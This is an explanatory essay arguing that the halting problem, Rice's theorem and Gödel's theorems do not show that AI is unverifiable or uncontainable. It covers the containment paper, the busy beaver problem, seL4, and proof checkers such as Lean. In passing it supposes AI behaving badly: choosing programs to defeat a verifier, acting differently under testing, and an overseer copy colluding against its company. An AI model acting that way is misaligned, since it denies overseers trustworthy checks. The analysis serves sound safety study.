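Sometimes a given theory can't prove whether a particular program halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) discusses two Turing machines. One has 744 states and halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is false. Any proof of the hypothesis is therefore a proof that this machine never halts. The other has 748 states. It searches through the proofs of the set theory ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent,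 this machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove that it never halts.

So it is possible to prove that a particular theory can't settle what a particular program does. That proof required a construction designed for ZF, and a stronger theory can settle the case. Somebody who claims that nobody can check a certain AI system needs an argument of this kind about that system, not just the undecidability of the halting problem.

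### "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained"

In an intermediate case, the program is fixed but the input varies. Some programs, called universal, take the text of any other program as input and run it. No checker can decide, for every input, whether a universal program halts, because that checker would solve the halting problem. An argument about one machine can therefore use Turing's theorem if the machine is universal in this sense and the claim covers all of its inputs.

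*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) relies on this. It defines a superintelligence as a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds, and models it as a program R that takes the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output. The function Harm(R, D) determines whether running R on D would harm humans. A second function, Control(R, D), uses Harm to block harmful runs and allow the rest.

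Their Theorem 1 is that no program computes Harm. The proof has four steps:

1. Assume that Harm exists, always stops, and is always right.
2. Take any Turing machine T and any input I. Write a program HaltHarm that runs T on I and, if T ever stops, goes on to run HarmHumans, a procedure that harms people.
3. T harms nobody, because it only writes symbols on its tape. So HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I.
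4. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm, with T and I as the input, therefore tells us whether T halts on I. This works for every T and I, so Harm would give us a halting-checker, which cannot exist.

The proof is correct. It uses the same construction as the proof of Rice's theorem, with "harms people" in place of "computes the successor function". It covers arbitrary programs and inputs, so Alfonseca and colleagues need a further step to reach R, the one machine they care about. Their Assumption 2 is that because R and the state of the world, D, are arbitrarily complex, R can simulate a universal Turing machine, and D includes all the inputs that such a machine can run. They also assume that R's language contains an operation that harms humans. They conclude, as Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable.

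A harmless program can satisfy Assumption 2. For example, a program could accept the text of any other program, simulate it, and print the result. Its language contains the harmful operation, but the program never uses it. If printing is harmless, a checker that outputs "harmless" for every input is right about this program. Harm was undecidable for HaltHarm because HaltHarm does its damage exactly when the simulated machine stops, and being able to simulate any machine doesn't create that connection.

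A machine could have the connection. An assistant that obeyed every instruction would obey "run T, and when it finishes, hurt somebody", and nobody could predict in general which such requests would end in harm. But we don't need to solve the halting problem to know that this assistant is dangerous, because it also obeys "hurt somebody". Similarly, we can't decide for every input whether HaltHarm will do harm, but we know that it harms people whenever T stops at once, and that is reason enough not to run it.

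The journal article makes a narrower claim than its title. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that Corollary 3 means "no single algorithm" solves arbitrary instances of the containment problem, and that the halting theorem doesn't make every program unpredictable. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, gives the same "no single algorithm" explanation, but its headline claims much more.

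### The Cambridge reply

Much of the press coverage presented the paper as a refutation of safe AI. In February 2021 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge answered that coverage with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which points out that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. No procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

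CSER also rejects Assumption 2. Designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and the problems we want solved are not arbitrary either. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that people could in principle carry out any program by hand, but they choose which ones to carry out for reasons, and we don't call them "unpredictable in principle". CSER concedes that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice, and that this could be a great source of risk.

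Alfonseca and colleagues foresaw part of this reply. They accept that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, and give train scheduling as an example. But they deny that this helps with superintelligence. They think a machine that helps us with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need a Turing-complete language, powerful sensors, and the state of the world as its input, and that current verification techniques can't verify such a machine.

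The disagreement is therefore about whether a system that people can check would be useful enough. Alfonseca and colleagues could be right that it wouldn't, because the more a system does in the world, the harder it is to define harm, let alone prove its absence. But this is a judgement about engineering, and Theorem 1 doesn't support it. A Turing-complete language doesn't in itself prevent checking, because people can write very simple programs in one. It might also be enough to check a small component that stands between the system and the world, roughly as Melo and colleagues propose in the work described below.

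*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* criticizes the paper on different grounds. It develops its own mathematical account of traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral, and concludes that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has such a trait. It finds that deciding this is impossible for some traits, but not necessarily for all.

### What a checker can give up

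A verifier that has to handle every program must have some weakness, but its designer can choose which one. A verifier is sound if it issues no false certificates, complete if it gives a verdict on every program in range, and always-answering if it always stops with some output, even if that output is "don't know". A complete verifier is always-answering, since it has to stop to give a verdict, but an always-answering verifier may be far from complete.

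These are four ways to check whether a program halts on a given input:

| Verifier | Sound? | Complete? | Always answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print "halts" for every program | No | Yes | Yes |
| Run the program and print "halts" if it stops | Yes | No | No |
| Run the program for a million steps, then print "halts" or "don't know" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Always print the correct verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes |

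Turing's theorem rules out only the last of these. For other extensional properties, Rice's theorem likewise rules out only a verifier that is both sound and complete over all programs. A sound verifier that always answers can be improved without limit, because whenever somebody proves the answer for a program on which it prints "don't know", a programmer can add that answer.

The Control function in Alfonseca and colleagues' paper must allow a run if and only if it does no harm. It therefore has to block every harmful run, which is the safety requirement, and also allow every harmless one. Theorem 1 does not rule out a gate that meets only the safety requirement, by blocking everything it cannot certify as harmless. In the extreme case the gate blocks every run, which is like locking the AI in a Faraday cage, a shielded enclosure that lets no signals out. Alfonseca and colleagues mention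 the cage as a way of being safe but forgoing the AI's benefits. How much useful work a less extreme gate would allow is an open question, and the theorem gives no estimate.

They also conclude that, at best, we'll have to accept a small but positive error rate when we decide whether a machine is harmful. This holds for a checker that must answer yes or no about every program. A sound verifier that may answer "don't know" never certifies a program falsely, and a proof about one program has no built-in error rate.

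Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's coauthors, says in the Max Planck Society's press release that a containment algorithm is unusable because, when it gives no output, people can't tell whether it is still analysing the threat or has stopped to contain the AI. A deadline solves this problem, because the AI doesn't run if there is no certificate by noon, for example.

### Building models that people can check

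Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept the impossibility result and draw a constructive conclusion from it in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), an earlier version of which they posted as *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They assume we already have a judge, a program that takes a model's input and output and returns True if the output is acceptable. They call a model aligned if the judge returns True for its output on every input.

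No verifier can decide whether every model is aligned. If one existed, a model could run it on its own code and do the opposite of the verdict, giving an unacceptable output after "aligned" and acceptable ones after "misaligned". Melo and colleagues comment that the "keyword here is arbitrary". Designers don't have to start with an arbitrary model, and can instead start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and operations that provably preserve it. Every finite combination then has the property too, so a program can list provably compliant models indefinitely.

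Their simplest example is a filter. It runs any model that is certain to stop and shows the output to the judge. If the judge accepts the output, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, it substitutes a stock answer that the judge is known to accept. The system therefore complies on every input, whatever the model does. A common small-scale version is a function that forces a network's confidence score to lie between 0 and 1. The filter needs extra computation and may make the system less accurate. In a bad case, it gives the stock answer nearly every time, so the system complies but is useless.

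The proposal also leaves the hardest part unsolved. Checking that a number lies between 0 and 1 is easy, but nobody knows how to write a judge for "this action will not lead to harm". Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and call defining the judge the main practical difficulty.

If people want to check a model instead of filtering it, they can use the fact that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of fixed size. It always stops, and an input of L bits has only 2^L possible values. A checker can try them all, so the question is decidable. At a billion inputs per second, the check takes:

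- for 32 bits, about four seconds;
- for 64 bits, about 585 years;
- for 80 bits, about 38 million years.

A prompt of a thousand characters, at eight bits each, has 8,000 bits, and the number of possible prompts has 2,409 digits.

A checker that can only run the model and look at its outputs has to try every input, because any input it skips might be the one that produces a bad output. It may not have to if it can read the model's weights. Melo and colleagues note that common networks behave linearly within each of many regions of the input space, so a checker can go through the regions instead of the individual inputs.

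Nobody has proved how much of this computing time is unavoidable for such a checker, and expert opinion on questions like this can be wrong. For about 25 years many computer scientists relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the hypothesis. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the proof checker Lean verified a version of OpenAI's proof with a slightly weaker bound on the running time, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. The new algorithm still doesn't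 run in polynomial time, the theoretical standard for a fast algorithm, and P versus NP remains open. It also doesn't make large networks easy to check, because translating one into 3-SAT produces far more variables than the network has input bits.

Melo and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. Properties of a program that always halts can still be undecidable if it accepts infinitely many inputs. For any Turing machine T, we can write a program that, on input n, runs T on a blank tape for n steps, then gives an unacceptable output if T has halted and an acceptable one otherwise. This program always stops, but it is aligned if and only if T never halts, so no checker can decide alignment for all programs of this kind. A checker can decide alignment if there is a fixed limit on running time, because a program that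 stops within N steps can read at most N symbols of its input, which leaves finitely many cases to try.

This matters for AI agents, which call a language model repeatedly, feeding in the results of their own actions. The model stops after a set number of steps each time it writes an answer, but the loop may have no end. A judge that sees each answer separately may also miss what the whole sequence does. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the entire agent into a final state after a certain number of steps. They stress that this would only make alignment checkable, and that a system that always stops can still be misaligned.

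### The five-state busy beaver

The best-documented example of an undecidable family with solvable members is the busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. It concerns all Turing machines with n states that read and write only 0 and 1 and start on a tape full of zeros. Some of these machines run forever, and S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before halting.

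No program computes S(n), the most steps an n-state machine can take before halting, for every n. If one did, we could find out whether an n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. People have still worked out S(n) for some values of n. S(1) is 1, S(2) is 6, S(3) is 21 and S(4) is 107.

Alfonseca and colleagues used this problem in their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, to illustrate how hard containment would be. The five-state record was then 47,176,870 steps, set by a machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989. About 40 machines with irregular behaviour were still unresolved. Everybody believed they ran for ever, but nobody had proved it, so one of them might have beaten the record. Alfonseca and colleagues found it reasonable to assume that checking a superintelligence would be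 harder than this. The passage on the unresolved machines is also in the 2021 version.

The 40 or so machines are the 43 cases left open by a 2003 program by Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet. In 2022 Tristan Stérin started an online collaboration to settle the remaining cases, mostly with volunteers who had no academic post. In 2024 a contributor called mxdys released a complete proof that S(5) is 47,176,870, written for Coq, a program that checks proofs.

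As Blanchard and colleagues explain, there are about 16.7 trillion ways to write a five-state machine, but after removing redundant versions the proof has to deal with 181,385,789. Since no universal decider exists, the collaborators wrote many partial ones, each of which settles a large family of machines. Most of them show that a machine never halts by finding a set of configurations (state, head position and tape contents) that includes the starting one, contains no halting configuration, and is closed, meaning that a step from any configuration in the set leads to another one in it. The machine can never leave such a set, so it never halts. The method is sound, and when it can't find a suitable set, it leaves the machine for another decider.

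No decider worked on thirteen of the machines, so they needed individual proofs. All thirteen were on Skelet's list or among those he said he had solved by hand. One of them enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine one step at a time.

Because S(5) is known, anyone can write a correct halting-checker for five-state machines that start on a blank tape. The checker runs the machine for 47,176,870 steps and, if it hasn't halted by then, reports that it never will. Turing's theorem could never have ruled out such a checker. There are finitely many five-state machines, so a table of the right answers had to exist, and the open question was whether people could fill it in. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 version that the problem is decidable for any given n, but that the complexity of the algorithm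 must grow without limit as n grows.

Experts have been too pessimistic about individual cases more than once. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a solution in 1983. In 1990 Brady wrongly predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Blanchard and colleagues now predict, partly as a joke, that nobody will ever prove the six-state value, S(6).

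They do have better reasons than their predecessors. One six-state machine, Antihydra, starts with 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and an odd number x with (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The estimated probability of this is below one in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved that it never happens. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a similar rule.

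CSER wrote that it takes deliberate effort to make a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Antihydra makes that less reassuring, because it was found in a search through small machines and nobody designed it to be difficult. But nobody has shown that its outcome is unpredictable in principle.

Progress on such machines continues, much of it with AI. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 unresolved six-state machines on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. Blanchard and colleagues had reported about 1,214 a year earlier. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge, describes a system built on the AI model Gemini that finds compact rules for such machines and proves them in Lean. According to iXBT's *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), the system did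 this for 11 machines that had no documented analysis, though whether they halt is still unknown.

AI has settled whether some machines with two states and five symbols halt. BusyBeaverWiki lists 22 proofs from October 2026, made with GPT-6 and another system called Aristotle, which cut the number of unresolved cases from 59 to 37. A second proof checker had confirmed all 22 by 3 November.

### Worst cases and typical cases

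Undecidability is a worst-case result. It means that every method fails on some instance, but it gives no information about how common such instances are. In the five-state problem, partial deciders left 13 of 181,385,789 machines undecided, or about one in 14 million. Nobody could have predicted that figure from Turing's theorem alone.

We shouldn't read too much into it, though, because nearly all tiny machines do something simple, and a large AI system is not a random draw from them. The share of hard cases also matters less if something, such as an AI, is choosing programs to defeat a particular verifier, because it would look for the ones that verifier handles badly. But the most it could get from a sound verifier is the output "don't know", and people could then refuse to run the program.

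Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet we use phones anyway, confident that we are not in one of the bad cases. They doubt that we could be equally confident about a superintelligence, because machine learning makes a system's later behaviour harder to foresee. The doubt is reasonable, and they add that computability theory can't resolve it.

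### Finite memory

Some people object that undecidability results don't apply to real machines, because a real computer has limited memory while a Turing machine has an unlimited tape. Strictly speaking, they are right about undecidability. A computer with M bits of memory and no outside input has 2^M possible states. If it runs for more than 2^M steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever, so a checker can always find out whether it halts.

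The checker doesn't need much memory. It can run two copies of the computer, one at double speed, until either the fast copy halts or both are in the same state, which means that the computer is in a loop. But this can take too long. Melo and colleagues contrast 2^80 steps, which they regard as tractable, with the 2^1,000,000 states of a computer with one megabit of memory, a number with 301,030 digits. Even 2^80 steps would take a million computers 38 years, at a billion steps per second each.

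Turing's argument also works when time is limited. Suppose a checker could predict within t steps whether any program will stop within 10t steps. Let q be a program that runs the checker on q itself. If the checker predicts that q will stop within 10t steps, q keeps running past that limit. Otherwise q stops at once, after little more than t steps. Either way, the checker is wrong about q. So a checker that has to be right about every program can't be much faster than running the program. A particular program may still have a shortcut, like the closed sets that settled the question for most five-state machines.

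With limited memory, the question is therefore decidable, but for some programs answering it would take an infeasible amount of computation. Gumbau Mezquita argues that undecidability returns when one method must cover all finite hardware configurations, but the question is still decidable for any single configuration.

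## Fixing the meaning of "verification"

An argument can use "every" and "some" correctly and still fail because a word changes meaning partway through, which logicians call equivocation. People use "verify" for at least six activities, and the theorems of Gödel, Turing and Rice rule out only two of them.

| What "verifying" means | Status |
|---|---|
| Deciding a property of every program | Impossible for any nontrivial extensional property, by Rice's theorem |
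| Proving a property of one program | Often possible; engineers have done it for real software |
| Checking a proof that somebody has already written | Mechanical |
| Proving a theory's consistency inside that theory | Impossible for consistent theories that meet the conditions of Gödel's second theorem |
| Testing a system on samples | Possible, but gives only statistical evidence |
| Confirming that a specification says what people want | Outside all of these theorems; people have to judge |

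### Proving a property of one program

An operating system's kernel is the part that controls the hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. seL4 is a very small kernel, with about 10,000 lines of verified code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always follows its specification, and a computer checked the proof. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because the proof covers only this kernel.

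The proof depends on assumptions. In 2009 these included the correctness of the compiler, the program that translates C into machine code. On some processors an automatic tool now proves that the machine code matches the C, so the compiler no longer needs to be trusted. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the remaining assumptions include these:

- About 340 lines of handwritten assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
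- About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel in the right state.
- The hardware works as the model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which information could escape. The developers know that it doesn't, since it leaves out timing.

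The record suggests that the proof is useful despite its many assumptions. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, although the kernel has been in use for over a decade and hundreds of tests run on every code change. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code that the kernel relies on. The project also cites a study in which researchers spent about six years of processor time feeding random C programs to CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. They found no case in which the version then under development produced wrong code, but they found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

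None of this means that anyone could soon prove a large AI model safe. A kernel is far smaller than such a model, and it has a precise specification, which we still lack for "safe".

### Checking a proof that somebody has written

Finding a proof can take centuries, but checking one written in a formal system is routine. Suppose line 7 of a proof is some statement P, line 12 is "if P then Q", and line 13 concludes Q from those two lines. The checker only has to compare the symbols in the three lines, whatever P and Q mean.

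The proof checker Lean works in a similar way, although its proofs look more like programs. A small component called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) checks every proof and does nothing else. Much larger programs, called tactics, help people find proofs. The Lean manual explains that bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, because every tactic has to produce a complete proof for the kernel to check. Proofs can therefore come from unreliable sources, including AI. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that computers confirmed the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is too long for anybody to read, in this way.

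Gödel's and Turing's theorems don't limit this activity, since by definition a machine can check any proof in a formal system.

### Testing, and asking whether the specification is right

Testing means running a system on a sample of cases and counting the failures. A system that fails once in every thousand uses has only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, so 3,000 passes with no failures are good evidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Equally good evidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion passes with no failures. The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that the system doesn't behave differently during testing. Neither assumption is safe for an AI that meets new situations or hostile users.

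Even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. The seL4 developers therefore test even their verified code, to confirm that the kernel does what they intended as well as what they wrote down. Lean's manual similarly warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement.

Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Lean accepted the proof, but in 2026 mathematicians disputed whether it answered the original question. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed asking about any "Lean-verified" proof: whether the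 statement is the right one, whether the file compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Software can do much of the work on the last three, but somebody has to read the statement to answer the first.

The gap can be wide in AI too. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) takes about 17 seconds. This would help a customer who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model. But "verified" here means only that the right model ran, and the reply could still be false or dangerous.

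### When a theory can prove its own consistency

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the usual source for the claim that no system can verify itself. The theorem applies only to theories that meet certain conditions, and the logician Dan Willard spent much of his career studying theories that narrowly fail to meet them.

One way to make a theory prove its own consistency is to add an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the theory's axioms, including this one. The Diagonalization Lemma lets us write such an axiom, and the theory then proves its own consistency in one line. But if the theory meets the conditions of Gödel's second theorem, the new axiom makes it inconsistent, because no consistent theory of that kind can prove its own consistency. Willard found theories weak enough to remain consistent after the addition.

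Some of Willard's theories prove that any two numbers have a sum but, unlike ordinary arithmetic, not that they always have a product. This matters because the proof of Gödel's second theorem requires the theory to reason about its own proofs, which it codes as numbers. Combining proofs produces much larger code numbers, and a theory that can't prove that such large numbers exist can't complete the reasoning.

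Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, describes where the boundary lies. It depends on the kind of proof in question:

- With ordinary proofs, some theories that don't even prove that every number has a next number can prove their own consistency. Natural theories that do prove this cannot.
- With semantic tableaux, a more restricted method that does not let a proof pass through lemmas, some theories that prove that sums always exist can prove their own consistency. Natural theories that prove that products always exist cannot.

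*A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) does something similar for sets, using a different construction.

These theories don't contradict Gödel's theorem, and Willard stresses that his results have "severe limits on their generality". The theories are too weak for most mathematics. Even when a theory can verify itself in this sense, its proof is poor evidence that it is consistent, since an inconsistent theory would prove its own consistency too. The reason to believe that one of Willard's theories is consistent is the argument he gives from outside it.

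Gödel seems to have read his second incompleteness theorem narrowly. David Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of mathematics by elementary methods, and many people think the theorem ended this programme. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) quotes an account by the logician Gerald Sacks, who said Gödel thought the theorem left the programme "very much alive and even more interesting than it initially was".

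### The substitution test

A reader can easily find equivocation on "verification" by replacing the word, wherever it occurs in the argument, with a full statement of one of its senses. The reader then checks whether every premise is still true, and repeats the test for each other sense. If no sense makes all the premises true together, the argument fails.

One argument says that no system can verify itself and that AI oversight is verification, so AI oversight is impossible. This has a gap even before we apply the test, because the first premise covers only self-verification, while most overseers are people or other programs. To give the argument its best chance, we can assume that a company uses one copy of a model to oversee another and that this counts as self-verification.

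| Sense of "verify" | "No system can verify itself" | "AI oversight is verification" |
|---|---|---|
| Decide a property of every program | True: no program can do this at all | False: the overseer has to judge one model, and can refuse when in doubt |
| Prove a property of one program, or check such a proof | False: a proof checker can check a proof about its own code | True only for small components, so far |
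| Prove a theory's consistency inside the theory | True under Gödel's conditions, false for Willard's theories | False: the overseer is looking for bad behaviour, not for contradictions between axioms |
| Test on samples | False: a program can run tests on a copy of itself | True of much oversight |
| Confirm that a specification says what people want | Unproved: no theorem covers this | True of part of the work |

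Every row contains a false or unproved premise. The argument seems convincing only because readers think of Gödel when they read the first premise and of testing and monitoring when they read the second.

A model overseeing its own copy is still a reasonable worry, because the two may share blind spots or cooperate against the company, and then the overseer's approval is worth little. Finding out how often this happens takes experiments, and Gödel's theorem doesn't help.

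### Who verifies the verifier?

Another argument for a limit on verification does not rely on a theorem. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, develops it from remarks by several earlier writers. Anyone who checks a proof might make a mistake, so someone should check the checker. The second checker might also be wrong, and eventually we run out of checkers. Yampolskiy concludes that no amount of checking gives "a 100% guarantee of correctness", only a probability that rises as more checkers agree.

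This is correct as a point about certainty, and it applies to all human knowledge. But it leaves open how much doubt remains after a check, which is what matters to people deciding whether to rely on something. A small checker leaves much less doubt than there was before, for three reasons.

First, it reduces how much people have to trust. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, has about 2.5 million lines. Instead of trusting all of its proofs, a reader only has to trust the kernel, the logic behind it and the statements of the theorems. The kernel is a small program, so experts can examine it closely.

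Second, a bug in the checker does harm only if it makes the checker accept a false proof, and most mistakes in proofs would not trigger most checker bugs.

Third, people can use several checkers. Suppose two checkers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a certain false proof. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that both accept it is one in a million. Real faults may be related, especially if somebody is looking for them.

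In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean's kernel accepted even though the proof was invalid. It exploited a missing check in the kernel, as Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, by exploiting an unrelated bug there. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it had copied that part of the kernel's method.

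The case shows that the regress is a real risk and how people can reduce it. The developers released a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving the report, and nanoda's bug had already been fixed. The current versions reject any proof that depends on either bug. An AI specialised in cybersecurity then found several more bugs in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

The developers next verified a proof checker itself. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Joachim Breitner built con-leche, a Lean checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both the program and the proof under his supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

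The regress remains. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in the kernel might have let a faulty proof through. The proof also assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel's second theorem prevents Lean's logic, if it is consistent, from proving its own consistency. *Type Checking in Lean 4* also points out that a proof about a program's text applies to the running program only if the compiler is correct. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. Lean's and Rust's compilers are unlikely to share a bug, so if both versions accept a proof, a compiler bug is very unlikely to be the reason.

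Each step leaves something to trust, but it is smaller or better tested than what it replaced. For comparison, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. Twelve referees spent four years on it and, according to Xataka, declared themselves 99% certain. Hales then organised a computer check, which took until 2014.

### "Unverifiability" as a single impossibility

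Yampolskiy uses "unverifiability" for a limit on checking mathematical proofs, software, the behaviour of intelligent agents "and all formal systems". The best argument for such a broad term is that it warns against overconfidence. Phrases such as "provably safe AI" may lead people to expect a guarantee about the world, which a proof can't give. The engineers behind seL4 acknowledge this on their page on assumptions, where they write that a faulty chip or a cosmic ray can defeat any proof and conclude that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

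But a limit this broad doesn't distinguish AI from anything else. Pocket calculators are unverifiable in this sense too, and so is Yampolskiy's own argument, as he acknowledges. He adds that it is "certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is". He expects that probabilistic methods could give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". If so, the practical question is how much assurance a given system needs and what achieving it would take. Calling the system "unverifiable" doesn't answer that question.

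The argument is weakest where it turns to AI. Yampolskiy writes that "AI cannot be verified because AI itself can serve as a verifier", having already argued that verifiers cannot be verified. If "verified" means "known to be correct beyond all possible doubt", he is right about both verifiers and AI, but the same holds for any computer that can run a proof checker. If it means "proved to meet a specification", verifiers can be verified, and con-leche is an example. Yampolskiy goes on to call AI "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe". This is true of every machine in the first sense, but readers are likely to understand it in the second, in which it would be alarming news about AI in particular.

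He separately claims that the more capable and general a system is, the less people can predict, control or verify it, which would set AI apart. He proposes this by analogy with pairs such as position and momentum in quantum mechanics, and offers no proof. It may well be true, and many people who work on AI safety worry about it.

Five years later the idea appeared in a catalogue of theorems. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort several dozen results by the mechanism that produces the impossibility:

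- Deduction: limits on what proofs and programs can settle, such as Gödel's and Turing's theorems.
- Indistinguishability: different causes produce the same data, so no amount of data can tell them apart.
- Induction: finite experience fits many different models.
- Tradeoffs: nobody can have every desirable property at once, as in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting.
- Intractability: the task is possible in principle but takes too many resources.

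This scheme is useful because a result about the resources a task requires calls for a different response than a result about logic. The survey also marks some entries as unproved or not rigorous, including the claims that AI is unexplainable and incomprehensible, and finds that others rest on implicit assumptions.

The column for proven results, however, has a plain "yes" for unverifiability. Brcic and Yampolskiy call it a corollary of Rice's theorem and cite the 2016 paper as the source. That paper relies on the regress, which is a good informal argument but not a theorem, and mentions Rice's theorem only in passing, as one of several further obstacles. Rice's theorem doesn't prove the broad claim either. It rules out a single decider for all software, but it has no bearing on the first item in the definition, the checking of mathematical proofs, which is mechanical. The same table also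 lists "Löb's Theorem (unverifiability)", which concerns what a theory can prove about its own soundness. "Unverifiability" therefore covers a theorem about all programs, a theorem about theories and a philosophical point about certainty, and a reader who sees "proven" beside it can't tell which of them the proof supports.

The survey's conclusion has a similar problem. Brcic and Yampolskiy write that nobody can ever obtain proofs of "100% guarantees of safety", because deductive systems have limits and because we live in a physical world whose axioms we don't know. The second reason is enough by itself. The first doesn't prevent a proof about a particular program, as seL4 shows. The difference matters for policy because engineers can respond to the second reason with better hardware, redundancy and monitoring, but might take the first to mean that a proof isn't worth attempting. Brcic and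 Yampolskiy don't draw that conclusion, and say that probabilistic guarantees are attainable.

In *Impossibility theorems in AI*, a list on his website, Brcic quotes Lipton, who thinks impossibility proofs are useful because they show where to attack a problem. Someone who learns that no method of kind X can solve a problem should look carefully at methods outside X. But Lipton complains that the proofs "often are not very careful about X". For Rice's theorem, the methods outside X include the seL4 proof, Lean's checks and ordinary testing.

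## Fixing the meaning of "self-reference" and "self-knowledge"

The claim that no machine can know itself invites the same kind of equivocation as the claim that nobody can verify one. Writers use "self-reference" and "self-knowledge" for at least five different things:

| What the system does | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions its own code | A program that prints how long its text is | Easy |
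| Holds a complete description of itself | A program that prints its whole text | Possible in any ordinary programming language |
| Predicts its own behaviour | A program that prints "this program will stop" and stops | Often possible, but not for an agent that reads the prediction and does the opposite |
| Proves its own reliability | A theory that proves that whatever it proves is true | Impossible under the conditions of Löb's theorem |
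| Is aware of its inner states | A language model that reports a change in its own processing | A question for experiments |

A system can have one of these abilities without the others. You can predict that you will drink coffee tomorrow without having a description of your brain, and a program that contains its own source code may be unable to work out whether it will ever stop.

### A program can hold its own complete text

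According to a common argument, no system can contain a full description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. For programs this is false. Consider an instruction in English:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anybody who carries it out prints the instruction itself, word for word. Programmers call a program that does this a quine, after W. V. Quine. This one is in Python:

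`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The variable s stores a template of the whole program with a gap marked %r. The last command fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result.

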